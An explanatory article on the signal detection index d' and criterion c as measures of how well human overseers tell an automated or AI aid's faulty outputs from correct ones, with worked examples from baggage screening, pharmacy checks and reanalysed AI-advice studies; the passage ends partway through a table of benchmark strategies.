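# The sensitivity index d' as a measure of how well people tell automation failures from correct outputs

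## Accepting or rejecting an automated output, and how d' scores it

The sensitivity index d' (read "d-prime") is a statistic from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. It measures how well an observer tells two kinds of event apart, separately from the observer's general readiness to report one of them. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint lights and tones. Researchers who study how people work with automated systems also use it to measure how well a person tells a machine's wrong outputs from its right ones.

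### One trial and its four outcomes

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) had 30 certified airport security screeners and 31 students search X-ray images of cabin bags for guns and knives. Half of the participants worked with an automated aid. At one of its settings, the aid displayed a red frame around the whole bag with the word "Target" above it when it detected a possible weapon, and "No target" otherwise. Participants had 20 seconds to either click "OK" or mark a suspicious item and click "Not OK".

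Suppose the red frame appears, but the screener takes a dark shape in the bag for an umbrella handle and clicks "OK". She has rejected the aid's output. If the bag is harmless, she has caught an automation failure, which is a single wrong output. If the bag holds a knife, she has overruled a correct warning. If she had clicked "Not OK", she would have accepted the output, rightly or wrongly. When the screen instead shows "No target", she rejects the output by marking a knife and clicking "Not OK", and she may again be right or wrong.

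How often an aid gives users an error to detect depends on its reliability, the share of its outputs that are correct. Chavaillaz and colleagues set reliability at 75%. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, where the target was always a knife, used an aid with 93% reliability, so about seven in every hundred verdicts were wrong.

Every trial ends in one of four ways.

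| | Person rejects the output | Person accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output faulty** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output correct** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The last label, "correct rejection", is awkward here because in this table it means that the person accepts a correct output. The term comes from experiments in which the observer correctly says that no signal is present.

Two rates summarize the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the person rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. The other two cells are the remainders (a person who rejects 75% of faulty outputs misses 25% of them). Because H is calculated only from faulty outputs and F only from correct ones, an experimenter can compare these rates across aids that fail often and aids that fail rarely, provided that enough failures occur to estimate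 H.

### The model behind the score

Neither rate measures skill by itself. A screener who overruled the aid on every bag would have a perfect hit rate but also a false-alarm rate (F) of 1. Signal detection theory interprets the two rates together by modelling how the screener reaches each decision. The standard version, given by Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, applies to automation failures as follows.

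Each output gives the person some amount of evidence that it is wrong. For the screener, this might be how little the framed shape resembles a weapon. The amount varies from trial to trial because bags differ and attention and perception fluctuate. Faulty outputs produce more of this evidence on average than correct ones, but some correct outputs look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. A plot of how often each amount occurs for each kind of output therefore has two bell-shaped curves (normal distributions) of equal width, side by side and partly overlapping.

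The person picks a criterion, which is a cut-off on this scale, and rejects any output whose evidence exceeds it. H is the share of the area under the "faulty" curve that lies beyond the criterion, and F is the same share for the "correct" curve. Moving the criterion raises or lowers both rates together. The person can catch more failures while rejecting fewer correct outputs only if the two curves are further apart, and d' is the distance between their peaks in units of their common standard deviation.

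The "noise" in signal detection theory can come from overlap between the categories being judged, not only from the senses. O'Brien and Feldman illustrate this with body height in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, a paper written for NASA in the early 1990s. Anyone can read a height of 5 feet 6 inches without error, but it could belong to a man or a woman because the heights of men and women overlap. An operator faces the same sort of problem when deciding from a clear temperature reading whether a cooling system is failing. So does someone who can easily read a machine's output but has to judge whether it is right.

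Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d' is unaffected by the placement of the cut-off only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Equal width is the more doubtful assumption. Researchers cannot check either assumption from acceptances and rejections alone; they need participants to give graded confidence ratings.

The theory grew from work on measurement and on radar. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, treated the felt heaviness of a weight as a noisy measurement that varies from one lift to the next, so people's mistakes could be used to estimate how far apart two sensations were. Radar researchers later studied how to tell a signal from random interference. In 1954 Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox published the mathematical theory, and Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to human vision. A 1966 book by David Green and Swets brought it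 into general use in psychology. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that radiologists were disturbed to find colleagues reading the same X-ray differently, and that different cut-offs turned out to be part of the reason. They also cite factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because their cut-off has changed, so remedies meant to improve their ability to detect faults would not address the cause.

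### Computing d' and c

The calculation needs one function, z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. z(p) is the point, counted in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the curve lies. Thus z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have it built in (NORMSINV in Excel). The two measures are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

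A little algebra shows why these formulas work. If the "correct" curve peaks at 0, the "faulty" curve peaks at d', and the cut-off is at k, then z(F) = −k, where F is the share of correct outputs beyond the cut-off, and z(H) = d' − k, where H is the share of faulty outputs beyond it. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes k and leaves d'. Multiplying their sum by −1/2 gives k − d'/2, which is c, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. When c is zero, the person favours neither response. When c is positive, the person is reluctant to reject, and when it is negative, the person is ready to reject.

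A d' of 0 means that the person rejects faulty and correct outputs at the same rate, whatever that rate is. Larger values are harder to picture because few people think in standard deviations, so the table translates them in three ways. The last column, which uses a conversion from Stanislaw and Todorov, shows how often the person would choose correctly if shown one faulty and one correct output together and asked which was faulty.

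| d' | H and F with a neutral cut-off (c = 0) | H if the person rejects 10% of correct outputs | Faulty output picked from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 and .50 | .10 | 50% |
| 1 | .69 and .31 | .39 | 76% |
| 2 | .84 and .16 | .76 | 92% |
| 3 | .93 and .07 | .96 | 98% |

A person with a d' of 1 who will reject at most a tenth of the correct outputs will let most failures through. With a d' of 3, the same person would catch nearly all of them. The scale has no upper limit. A negative value would mean that the person rejects correct outputs more readily than faulty ones, which usually reflects chance in a small sample or confusion about which button is which. An H or F of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so researchers normally adjust such rates before computing d'.

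### Two people with the same sensitivity

Take an aid that produces 200 outputs, 40 of them faulty, for a reliability of 80%. Two people check all of them.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs rejected (of 40) | 30 | 36 |
| Correct outputs rejected (of 160) | 16 | 40 |
| H | .75 | .90 |
| F | .10 | .25 |
| d' | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| c | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Decisions that are right | 174 (87%) | 156 (78%) |

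For person A, z(.75) is 0.67 and z(.10) is −1.28, so d' is 1.96 (calculated before rounding the two terms). For person B, the terms are 1.28 and −0.67, which give the same d'. In the model, the two curves are equally far apart for both people, but their cut-offs differ. A's cut-off is 0.30 standard deviations above the midpoint between the curves, and B's is the same distance below it.

B looks like the better checker by hit rate alone, but A looks better by accuracy. Correct outputs outnumber faulty ones by four to one, so a low cut-off creates many more chances to reject a correct output than to catch a faulty one. A third person who accepted everything would be right 160 times out of 200, or 80%, which is more accurate than B, despite catching no failures. Accuracy is therefore a seriously flawed measure of whether people notice a reliable machine's errors, because they can score well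 by simply accepting its outputs.

B may still have chosen well. Compared with A, B catches six more failures and rejects 24 more correct outputs, so B's cut-off is better if missing a failure is more than four times as bad as a needless rejection. That could easily be true at an airport checkpoint, where a needless rejection means a bag search and a missed failure may mean a weapon on board. d' can't be used to decide which cut-off is better, because it doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is.

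### What happens when the correct output is the signal

Nothing in the mathematics dictates which kind of output plays the part of the signal. Some researchers choose the correct ones and score a hit whenever a person accepts good advice. The new hit rate is then the share of correct outputs accepted, 1 − F, and the new false-alarm rate is the share of faulty outputs accepted, 1 − H. Because the normal curve is symmetrical, z(1 − p) equals −z(p). So the new d' is

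z(1 − F) − z(1 − H) = −z(F) + z(H) = d'

and the new c is

−½ [z(1 − F) + z(1 − H)] = ½ [z(F) + z(H)] = −c

Sensitivity stays the same and the criterion changes sign. Under this scoring, person A has a hit rate of .90, a false-alarm rate of .25 and a c of −0.30, the same figures person B had before. A results table with these numbers could therefore describe someone who hesitates to overrule the machine or someone who does so readily, and readers can tell which only if they know how a hit was defined.

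Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the reversed labels. They reanalysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system, on matters from skin cancer to deepfake videos. Their rates cover only cases in which the person's own judgement and the AI advice disagreed. In these cases, people adopted the advice 34% of the time when it was correct and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. With faulty advice as the signal, the average rates are H = .80 and F = .66, which give a d' of roughly 0.43 and a c of about −0.63. With the labels that Berger and colleagues use, d' is still 0.43 but c is +0.63, so they describe people as conservative in taking advice. Both values of c fit the same behaviour, because people who disagreed with the AI usually rejected its advice, and they rejected wrong advice only a little more often than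 correct advice.

The formula is a second source of confusion. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign in c, which reverses the scale again. Readers therefore need to check both the labels and the formula before interpreting the sign of a published c.

### The aid's d', task d' and failure d'

The choice of label does not affect d', but the choice of what the person is supposed to detect does, and the literature uses the same symbol for three quantities. The aid's own d' measures how well it separates, say, bags with weapons from bags without. The person's task d' measures how well the person makes the same distinction, whether alone or with the aid. The person's failure d' measures how well the person tells the aid's faulty outputs from its correct ones.

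In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to check images of filled pill bottles against a reference image, with an AI aid that recommended accepting or rejecting each bottle. Of 100 bottles, 24 held the wrong drug. The researchers fixed the aid's performance in advance, and its 100 recommendations fall into four groups.

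| Bottle | Aid's recommendation | Trials | For task d', rejecting the bottle is a | For failure d', overruling the aid is a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | Reject | 22 | Hit | False alarm |
| Wrong drug | Accept | 2 | Hit | Hit |
| Right drug | Reject | 16 | False alarm | Hit |
| Right drug | Accept | 60 | False alarm | False alarm |

The aid flagged 22 of the 24 wrong bottles (.92) and 16 of the 76 right ones (.21), which gives it a d' of 2.19 and a c of −0.29, a bias towards flagging. A pharmacist's task d' compares the same two groups of bottles. Failure d' instead compares the 18 trials on which the aid's recommendation was wrong with the 82 on which it was right. "Reject" also changes meaning, from rejecting the bottle to rejecting the aid's output, so a pharmacist who accepts a bottle that the aid has flagged is rejecting the output.

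Suppose a pharmacist copies the aid's recommendation on all 100 trials. Her task d' is 2.19, a respectable score and the same as the aid's. She has overruled no recommendations, faulty or correct, so her H and F for failures are both 0, and most researchers would set her d' for failures to 0. Someone who saw only her task d' would think she was good at checking the aid's recommendations. She may be, but these trials provide no evidence of it.

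Many studies of automation report d' for the task itself. Chavaillaz and colleagues, for example, report that experts had a higher d' than novices for detecting weapons in bags, and that the aid improved novices' d' more. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* measures the joint sensitivity of the person and the aid. This sensitivity was well below the statistical ideal and closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models of how their judgements might be combined.

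Other work considers the aid's d' as well as the person's. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives a human and an automated module separate d' values for sorting the same objects into targets and noise. O'Brien and Feldman varied the aid's d' in an experiment where participants used four numerical gauges and an automated adviser to judge whether a system was normal or malfunctioning. Each gauge had a d' of 0.649, and the four together 1.298. The adviser's d' was 0.191, 0.929, 1.667 or 2.774, ranging from much worse than the gauges to much better. The participants' task d' rose with the adviser's at an increasing rate. It would have stayed flat if they had used only the gauges, and risen in a straight line if they had used only the advice. The result is evidence about how people combine sources, but measuring how well they could spot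 the adviser's mistakes would require sorting the trials by whether the advice was right.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose that sorting for people who oversee AI. They treat detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs as a signal detection problem, and Berger and colleagues based their approach to advice on this work. In both, the event to detect is a property of the machine's output, so the resulting measure is a failure d'.

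### Trust and dependence

Experiments of this kind usually study trust, which d' does not measure. Kim and colleagues adopt a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They recorded it by asking the pharmacists after every trial to mark a line running from no trust to complete trust. Chavaillaz and colleagues used a 12-item questionnaire at the end of the session.

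Dependence is a behaviour, the extent to which a person's decisions follow the aid, whether its outputs are right or wrong. In the example of the 200 outputs, person A accepts 154 (77%) and person B accepts 124 (62%), so A depends on the aid more than B does, although their failure d' is identical. An observer can work this out from their decisions, without any reports of trust. A questionnaire could find them equally trusting, or find B more trusting.

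In the X-ray screening task, experts and novices gave the aid similar trust ratings, but the experts followed it more often, both when it signalled a target (which the engineer Joachim Meyer calls compliance) and when it did not (reliance). Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that experts used the aid to confirm decisions they had already made through their own expertise, while novices used it as a guide. But their measure of following counts every agreement with the aid, whatever the reason for it, and a skilled screener will often agree with an aid that is right three times in four even when ignoring it.

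## The case for d' as the measure of catching automation failures

The argument for failure d' starts with human oversight, which Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires for AI systems used in high-risk areas such as hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's outputs. Langer and colleagues argue that reliable detection of errors is crucial to such oversight. Overseers who can't tell wrong outputs from right ones can override the system more often, but they will then replace good decisions along with bad ones.

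Auditors also need to find out whether oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. In one, an auditor works through a checklist, which might ask whether someone has warned the overseer about trusting AI too much and whether there is a stop button. An overseer who never catches an error could pass. In the other, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record which faulty outputs they detect and override. This experiment costs much more, and its results may not carry over from one workplace to another, but it tests the ability that matters. It also requires a score, and supporters of d' think d' is the right one.

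Their claim covers only part of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat error detection as one of three ways oversight can reduce harm. The other two are handover and synergy. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Synergy requires people to correct the system's errors and accept its good outputs, ideally so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Failure d' fits error detection best. It is of little use when a driver must take the wheel because the autopilot has switched off, since there is no output to accept or reject. Gaube and colleagues also point out that overseers need the authority and the means to intervene, which participants in an experiment automatically have.

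### Different causes, different remedies

Langer and colleagues divide error detection into sensitivity and response bias. They define response bias, which c measures, as the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence. They propose that features of the task, the system and the person may affect both. The distinction is useful in practice because an overseer with low sensitivity needs different help from one with a badly placed cut-off for reporting errors.

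Gaube and colleagues describe more fully what can go wrong. Overseers may never receive the relevant cues, or may receive them late or scattered across several systems. Poor displays, too little viewing time and gaps in attention or training can stop them from noticing cues. Their prior beliefs, and the downsides they expect from errors and interventions, influence how they interpret the cues they notice. Signal detection theory suggests how to sort these problems into sensitivity and bias, which the framework itself does not do. Missing or unnoticed cues bring the "faulty" and "correct" curves closer together, which lowers d'. Expected downsides, and beliefs about how often the aid fails, move the cut-off. Interpretation can affect either d' or the cut-off. Training someone to read a warning sign properly raises d', while fear of blame for a wrong override raises c.

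The theory also gives the best position for the cut-off. Let x be the strength of the evidence that an output is faulty, measured from the midpoint between the two peaks. At x, the "faulty" curve is e^(d'x) times as high as the "correct" curve. If r is the aid's reliability, the odds that the output is faulty are therefore e^(d'x) × (1 − r)/r. Rejecting is worthwhile when these odds exceed the cost of a needless rejection divided by the cost of a missed failure. Solving for x gives the ideal criterion:

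c = (1/d') × ln[ r/(1 − r) × cost of needless rejection / cost of missed failure ]

Suppose missing a failure is as harmful as rejecting a correct output, and a person has a d' of 2. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, the ideal c is 0.69, and the person should catch 62% of failures. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the ideal c rises to 1.47, and the person should catch only 32%. The person's ability hasn't changed and the decisions are the best available, though a researcher might mistake the drop for complacency. Training in how to spot errors would be the wrong response. If missed failures in fact do far more harm than needless rejections, the remedy is to make that clear to the person or to change the incentives.

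A bad cut-off can also reduce accuracy even when d' is good. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, asks how often doctors who diagnose 80% of patients correctly could tell the right answers from the wrong ones of a hypothetical AI system that gets 90% right. If the diagnosis is a simple yes or no, and the doctors and the AI make their mistakes independently, a doctor who overrules the AI whenever she disagrees will reject 80% of its wrong diagnoses and 20% of its right ones. Her d' is 1.68, but accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a diagnosis are equally bad, the ideal cut-off for the same d' would have her reject about 32% of the wrong diagnoses and 2% of the right ones, and accuracy would rise to 92%. So even the ideal cut-off gains only two percentage points over the AI alone, and a larger gain requires a higher d'.

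Experiments offer some support for treating sensitivity and bias separately. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. A control group worked alone. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these got only the recommendations, one also got explanations, and one also got tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore evidence but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion, c, did. It was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups with recommendations than in the control group, so these participants needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher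 d', but their knowledge had no effect on c.

We would expect this pattern if sensitivity and bias have different causes, but the experiment is only indirect evidence about oversight because the signal was the theme, not a fault in the AI's recommendation. Benk and Miller therefore measured task d'. Each person also judged only 20 sets, ten of them in training, so individual estimates of d' are noisy, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the groups were equally sensitive.

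*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* is closer to the question because participants had to validate information that an AI had extracted. It reports two online experiments in which both the information participants received beforehand and the way information was presented during the task affected how well they detected errors. This suggests that designers can improve poor detection.

### Unfair outputs

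To compute H and F, researchers must know which outputs were faulty. They can usually identify inaccurate outputs by checking them against a fact, such as a biopsy result. Langer and colleagues extend the analysis to unfair outputs, and they recognize that researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. Researchers have to choose because, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note, the various definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once.

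The choice of standard for what counts as a failure can change d' a great deal. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 hiring recommendations and flags 30 as unfair. Under one standard, 20 of the recommendations are unfair, and she has flagged 14 of them along with 16 of the 80 fair ones. Her hit rate H is .70, her false-alarm rate F is .20 and her d' is 1.37. Under a second standard, a different set of 20 is unfair, and she has flagged only 8 of those and 22 of the rest. Her H is now .40, her F is .28 and her d' is 0.34. She may have been applying the first standard quite accurately, so the second score doesn't show that she is bad at detecting unfairness.

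This problem also arises in law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider a company that sells a system for selecting job interview candidates and specifies minimum selection rates for minority groups as its test of unfairness. They ask whether the person who oversees the system for an employer would be bound by the seller's interpretation. If this is unclear, it is also unclear which of that person's judgments should be scored as correct.

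Some forms of unfairness can only be seen across many decisions, such as a system selecting men and women at different rates. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign group fairness to oversight that uses data gathered over days or weeks. An experimenter could still compute d' by asking people to judge batches of decisions as fair or unfair, but each batch would count as one trial, so a hundred decisions in batches of 20 would yield only five trials.

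Percent correct and the share of failures caught also require someone to decide which outputs were unfair, so this requirement is no reason to prefer them to d'. One advantage of signal detection is that researchers must state their standard before they can count any response as a hit.

### What the usual scores reward

Percent correct, agreement with the aid and the share of failures caught are all easier to explain than d'. The trouble with percent correct is that it depends on the aid as well as on the person:

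percent correct = (1 − r) × H + r × (1 − F)

Persons A and B had the same d', but with an aid that was right 80% of the time, A made 87% of decisions correctly and B made 78%. If they kept the same H and F with an aid that was right half the time, both would score 82.5%. With an aid that was right 95% of the time, A would score 89% and B 76%. A study could therefore find a large difference in accuracy between two people, or none, depending on how many failures the experimenter included.

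A person can maximize agreement, the share of outputs they accept, by accepting everything, and can maximize H, the share of failures they catch, by rejecting everything. The table compares these two strategies with a checker who has a d' of 2 and uses the ideal cut-off for when missing a failure and rejecting a correct output are equally bad.

| Strategy | Aid's reliability | Percent correct | Agreement | Failures caught | d' |
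|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Accept everything | 95% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Reject everything | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Reject everything | 95% | 5% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Skilled checker | 80% | 89% | 84% | 62% | 2 |
| Skilled checker | 95% | 96% | 98% | 32% | 2 |

With the more reliable aid, percent correct is nearly the same for the skilled checker as for someone who accepts every output without looking. Agreement with the aid is highest for the person who accepts everything. The share of failures caught is highest for the person who rejects everything, and the skilled checker's share is half as large with the more reliable aid as with the less reliable one. Of these measures, only d' is the same for the skilled checker with both aids and zero for the people who accept or reject everything.

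Supporters of d' say it would let researchers compare people across studies even if one aid failed far more often than another, and even if one group was much more willing to reject outputs. This depends on the model's assumption of two normal curves of equal width, and on the failures being equally hard to spot. A more reliable aid may no longer make the obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain may be subtler. A person's d' would then fall, as it should, because the failures are harder to detect. Researchers who care most about the consequences of decisions may prefer decision-theoretic measures, which score people by the payoff they achieve.

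### Ten datasets of people taking AI advice

The largest application of Langer's approach so far is the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, which covers 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Doctors diagnosed skin lesions or growths seen during colonoscopies. Others judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, whether hotel reviews were fake, whether news headlines were true, whether videos were deepfakes, and whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall, but its accuracy ranged from 52% for the headlines to 87% for the hotel reviews, so percent correct would be a poor basis for comparing how people handled the AI's advice across tasks.

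Some of the advice counted as wrong was only uncertain. The AI that checked headlines labeled about 65% of the true ones "unsure", and the researchers counted that as incorrect. They did the same with uncertain colonoscopy diagnoses. Ignoring uncertain advice is not the same as catching a false claim, so d' may mean something different in these datasets.

The researchers had two ways to find out whether people accepted advice. In five of the studies, the same person judged a case first without AI advice and then with it, so the researchers could see whether the person switched. This evidence is direct but imperfect. The endoscopists, for example, saw each batch of colonoscopy videos again at least two weeks later, and some would presumably have changed their diagnosis without advice.

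The other studies used separate groups with and without advice, so the researchers could not observe anyone changing their mind. They instead inferred acceptance by comparing the two groups on each case. If 40% of the unadvised group disagreed with the AI but only 30% of the advised group did, disagreement had fallen by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, giving an acceptance rate of 25%. When everyone in the unadvised group agreed with the AI, the researchers set the rate to zero. This treats cases with nothing to accept as refusals, so people appear more resistant to advice than they are. It probably also lowers d', since people are more likely to agree unanimously with an AI when it is right.

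Both methods cover only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, a restriction that itself affects d'. Berger and colleagues assume that people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them, and that people and the AI make errors independently. Let p be a person's accuracy alone and a the AI's accuracy. With H and F as defined in this reference, the accuracy of an advised person is

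p × a + p(1 − a) × H + (1 − p)a × (1 − F)

The first term covers cases in which the person and the advice are both right initially. In the second, the person is right and rejects wrong advice. In the third, the person is wrong and adopts correct advice. When both are wrong, the answer stays wrong.

The comparison is with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides between them. When both people have accuracy p, the formula becomes

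p × a + p(1 − a) × p + (1 − p)a × p

The second person's accuracy, p, has replaced both H and 1 − F. An advised person with a neutral criterion will therefore match the tree when H equals p, which requires a d' of 2z(p). The required d' grows quickly with people's accuracy when working alone. For book reviews, where they were right 88% of the time, it is 2.35. For hotel reviews, where they were right 51% of the time, it is 0.05.

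These figures help explain what Berger and colleagues found in the two datasets. With book reviews, people's criterion was already close to neutral, so they could have caught up with the tree only through a large increase in d'. With hotel reviews, people discriminated poorly but also took too little advice from an AI that was right 87% of the time, and they could have caught up just by accepting more of it. The researchers report stark differences in d' and c between the datasets but plot the values without listing them.

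The tree was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It also took more work, because 20% to 49% of cases needed a second person. In a further 50,390 decisions, the AI explained its advice or offered explanations in place of advice. The tree did better in 11 of these 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three, all involving hotel reviews. The researchers found no clear overall change in either d' or c when the AI gave explanations.

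In 37 of 41 comparisons, the signal detection model correctly predicted whether the tree or the advised people would be more accurate. The comparisons included the explained conditions and groups of low, middling and high performers. The four errors involved differences that were small or poorly supported by the data. The count overstates the model's success, because the tree won most of the comparisons and always picking it would also have done well. The researchers also estimated d' and c from the same decisions whose accuracy they were predicting. And since d' and c are another way of writing the two acceptance rates, the accuracy formula would work equally well without them. They are useful because they show why advised people fell short, which a single accuracy figure can't do.

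### Poor discrimination or too little acceptance?

The averages across all ten datasets illustrate this diagnosis. Advised people adopted 34% of correct opposing advice and rejected 80% of wrong opposing advice. The second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was correct and against it in 47% of the cases where it was wrong.

| | Person who receives advice | Independent tiebreaker |
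|---|---|---|
| H (wrong AI answers rejected) | .80 | .47 |
| F (correct AI answers rejected) | .66 | .29 |
| d' | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| c | −0.63 | +0.31 |

The values of d' and c were calculated from averaged rates, not estimated by Berger and his co-authors. Averaging the rates of people with different cut-offs usually makes d' too low, so the size of these figures is less reliable than the contrast between the columns. The value of d' is nearly the same in both columns, but c is positive in one and negative in the other.

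By a rough calculation, the criterion accounts for nearly all of the accuracy gap between advised people and the tiebreakers. The person disagreed with a correct AI in 21% of all cases and with a wrong AI in 13%. Advised people reached the right answer in 34% of the first group and 80% of the second, or 17.5% of all cases, while the tiebreakers did so in 21.0%. If advised people had kept their own d' but used the tiebreakers' criterion, they would have reached 20.7%. To close the 3.5-point gap through discrimination alone, they would have had to raise their d' from 0.43 to about 1.05.

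In their abstract, Berger and colleagues say the tree does better because people cannot discriminate well enough between correct and incorrect advice. Later they add that people take too little advice. On these averages, taking too little advice accounts for more of the difference between the methods. Poor discrimination explains why neither method does very well. Someone who sided with the AI in every disagreement would also be right in 21% of all cases, and even the ideal cut-off for a d' of 0.43 would raise this only to about 21.5%.

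The tiebreaker never sees the AI's answer, so her criterion c can't measure her willingness to accept it. It reflects how often her own judgement happens to match the AI's. The rates also conflict with the model's assumption that people and the AI make mistakes independently. If they did, the tiebreaker should have been right about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, but she was right in 71% of the cases the AI got right and 47% of those it got wrong. People and AI systems evidently tend to find the same cases difficult. Even so, the comparison supports the objection to using the share of failures caught as the only measure. By that score, advised people (80%) would look far better at spotting the AI's mistakes than the tiebreakers (47%), but most of the difference comes from how readily advised people rejected the AI's answers, right or wrong.

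## The case for scoring the person and the machine together

An airport that gives its screeners an automated aid wants them to find weapons, and cares less whether they do so by catching the aid's mistakes or by following its correct warnings. Researchers in an older line of work therefore score the person and the aid as a pair. They compute task d' from the person's final decisions, made with the aid's help, and compare it with the best the two could have achieved together.

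Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, made an early case for scoring the person and the machine together. They considered factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts an operator, who then checks the data and confirms or dismisses the alarm. They modelled the two as one detection system with two noisy, partly correlated sources of evidence. Engineers usually set the alarm threshold to give the monitor the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the pair, whose performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's way of monitoring. Scoring only the monitor would not reveal this. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

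### Effective d' and efficiency

Effective d', which some papers call aided or team d', is the task d' of the person and the aid together. It equals z(h) − z(f), where h is the share of signals that the person finally reports and f is the share of non-signals that the person wrongly reports as signals. H and F still refer to faulty and correct outputs of the aid.

Efficiency compares this score with the best possible one:

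efficiency = (effective d' / best possible d')²

Researchers in signal detection theory traditionally square the ratio because the squared d' values of independent sources add together. An efficiency of 50% then means the pair did as well as an ideal decision maker with half the evidence. Some instead report the shortfall in d', which avoids confusion between the ratio and its square.

Both measures need a value for the best possible d', and that depends on what the aid tells the person.

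### What a pair could achieve

Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time, with no bias, and an aid is right 93% of the time. Their d' values are 1.68 and 2.95. Suppose also that signals and non-signals are equally common, and that the person and the aid make their errors independently.

The highest benchmark applies when the aid reports how strong its evidence is, not just a verdict. The person can then add the aid's reading to her own, giving each a weight. Suppose the weights are w₁ and w₂. The weighted sum is higher on signal trials than on other trials by w₁d'₁ + w₂d'₂ on average, and its standard deviation is √(w₁² + w₂²). The ratio of these two quantities is the d' of the sum, and it is largest when each weight is proportional to that source's own d'. It then becomes

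d' = √(d'₁² + d'₂²)

For this pair, the result is 3.40 (calculated before rounding), and the aid's reading should count 1.75 times as much as the person's. A person who can't work out the weights loses little by weighting both readings equally, which gives (d'₁ + d'₂)/√2 = 3.28.

Many aids give only a yes or a no. For these, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model in 1985. The person uses one cut-off after the aid reports a signal and another after it reports none. If p is the probability of a signal given the aid's verdict, and both kinds of error are equally costly, the rule for the ideal criterion becomes

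c = (1/d') × ln[(1 − p)/p]

where d' is the person's own.

In the example, p is .93 after a "yes", so the ideal cut-off is −1.54. With that cut-off, the person reports 99% of real signals and 76% of the non-signals that the aid has wrongly flagged. After a "no", the cut-off is +1.54, and she reports 24% of the signals that the aid has missed and just under 1% of non-signals. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the online supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025) by Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, sets out how to combine these rates. Each is weighted by how often the aid gives that verdict:

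h = (.991 × .93) + (.243 × .07) = .939

By symmetry, f is .061, and effective d' is 3.09. The supplement also gives a shortcut that Meyer and Kuchar published in 2021, √(d'₁² + d'₂² − 0.3 d'₁d'₂), which yields 3.17. By either calculation, this pair is less sensitive than it would be if the aid gave its full evidence instead of only a verdict.

Other benchmarks describe cruder strategies. The pair could leave every decision to its more sensitive member, which gives the higher of the two d' values. Under the no/no rule, the pair answers "no signal" only if both members do. Pollack and Madans studied this rule in 1964, along with the opposite rule, under which the pair answers "signal" only if both members do.

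The last two strategies settle disagreements at random. In the coin-flip model, the person follows the aid in half of them. In probability matching, the person follows it with probability r, the aid's reliability, which is 93% here. The pair's h is then r times the aid's h plus (1 − r) times the person's, and f is calculated the same way. The name comes from experiments in which people guess repeatedly between two outcomes. If one outcome occurs 70% of the time, many people choose it on about 70% of trials, although they would be right more often if they always chose it.

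| Strategy | Effective d' | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting of graded evidence | 3.40 | 95.5% |
| Equal weighting of graded evidence | 3.28 | 94.9% |
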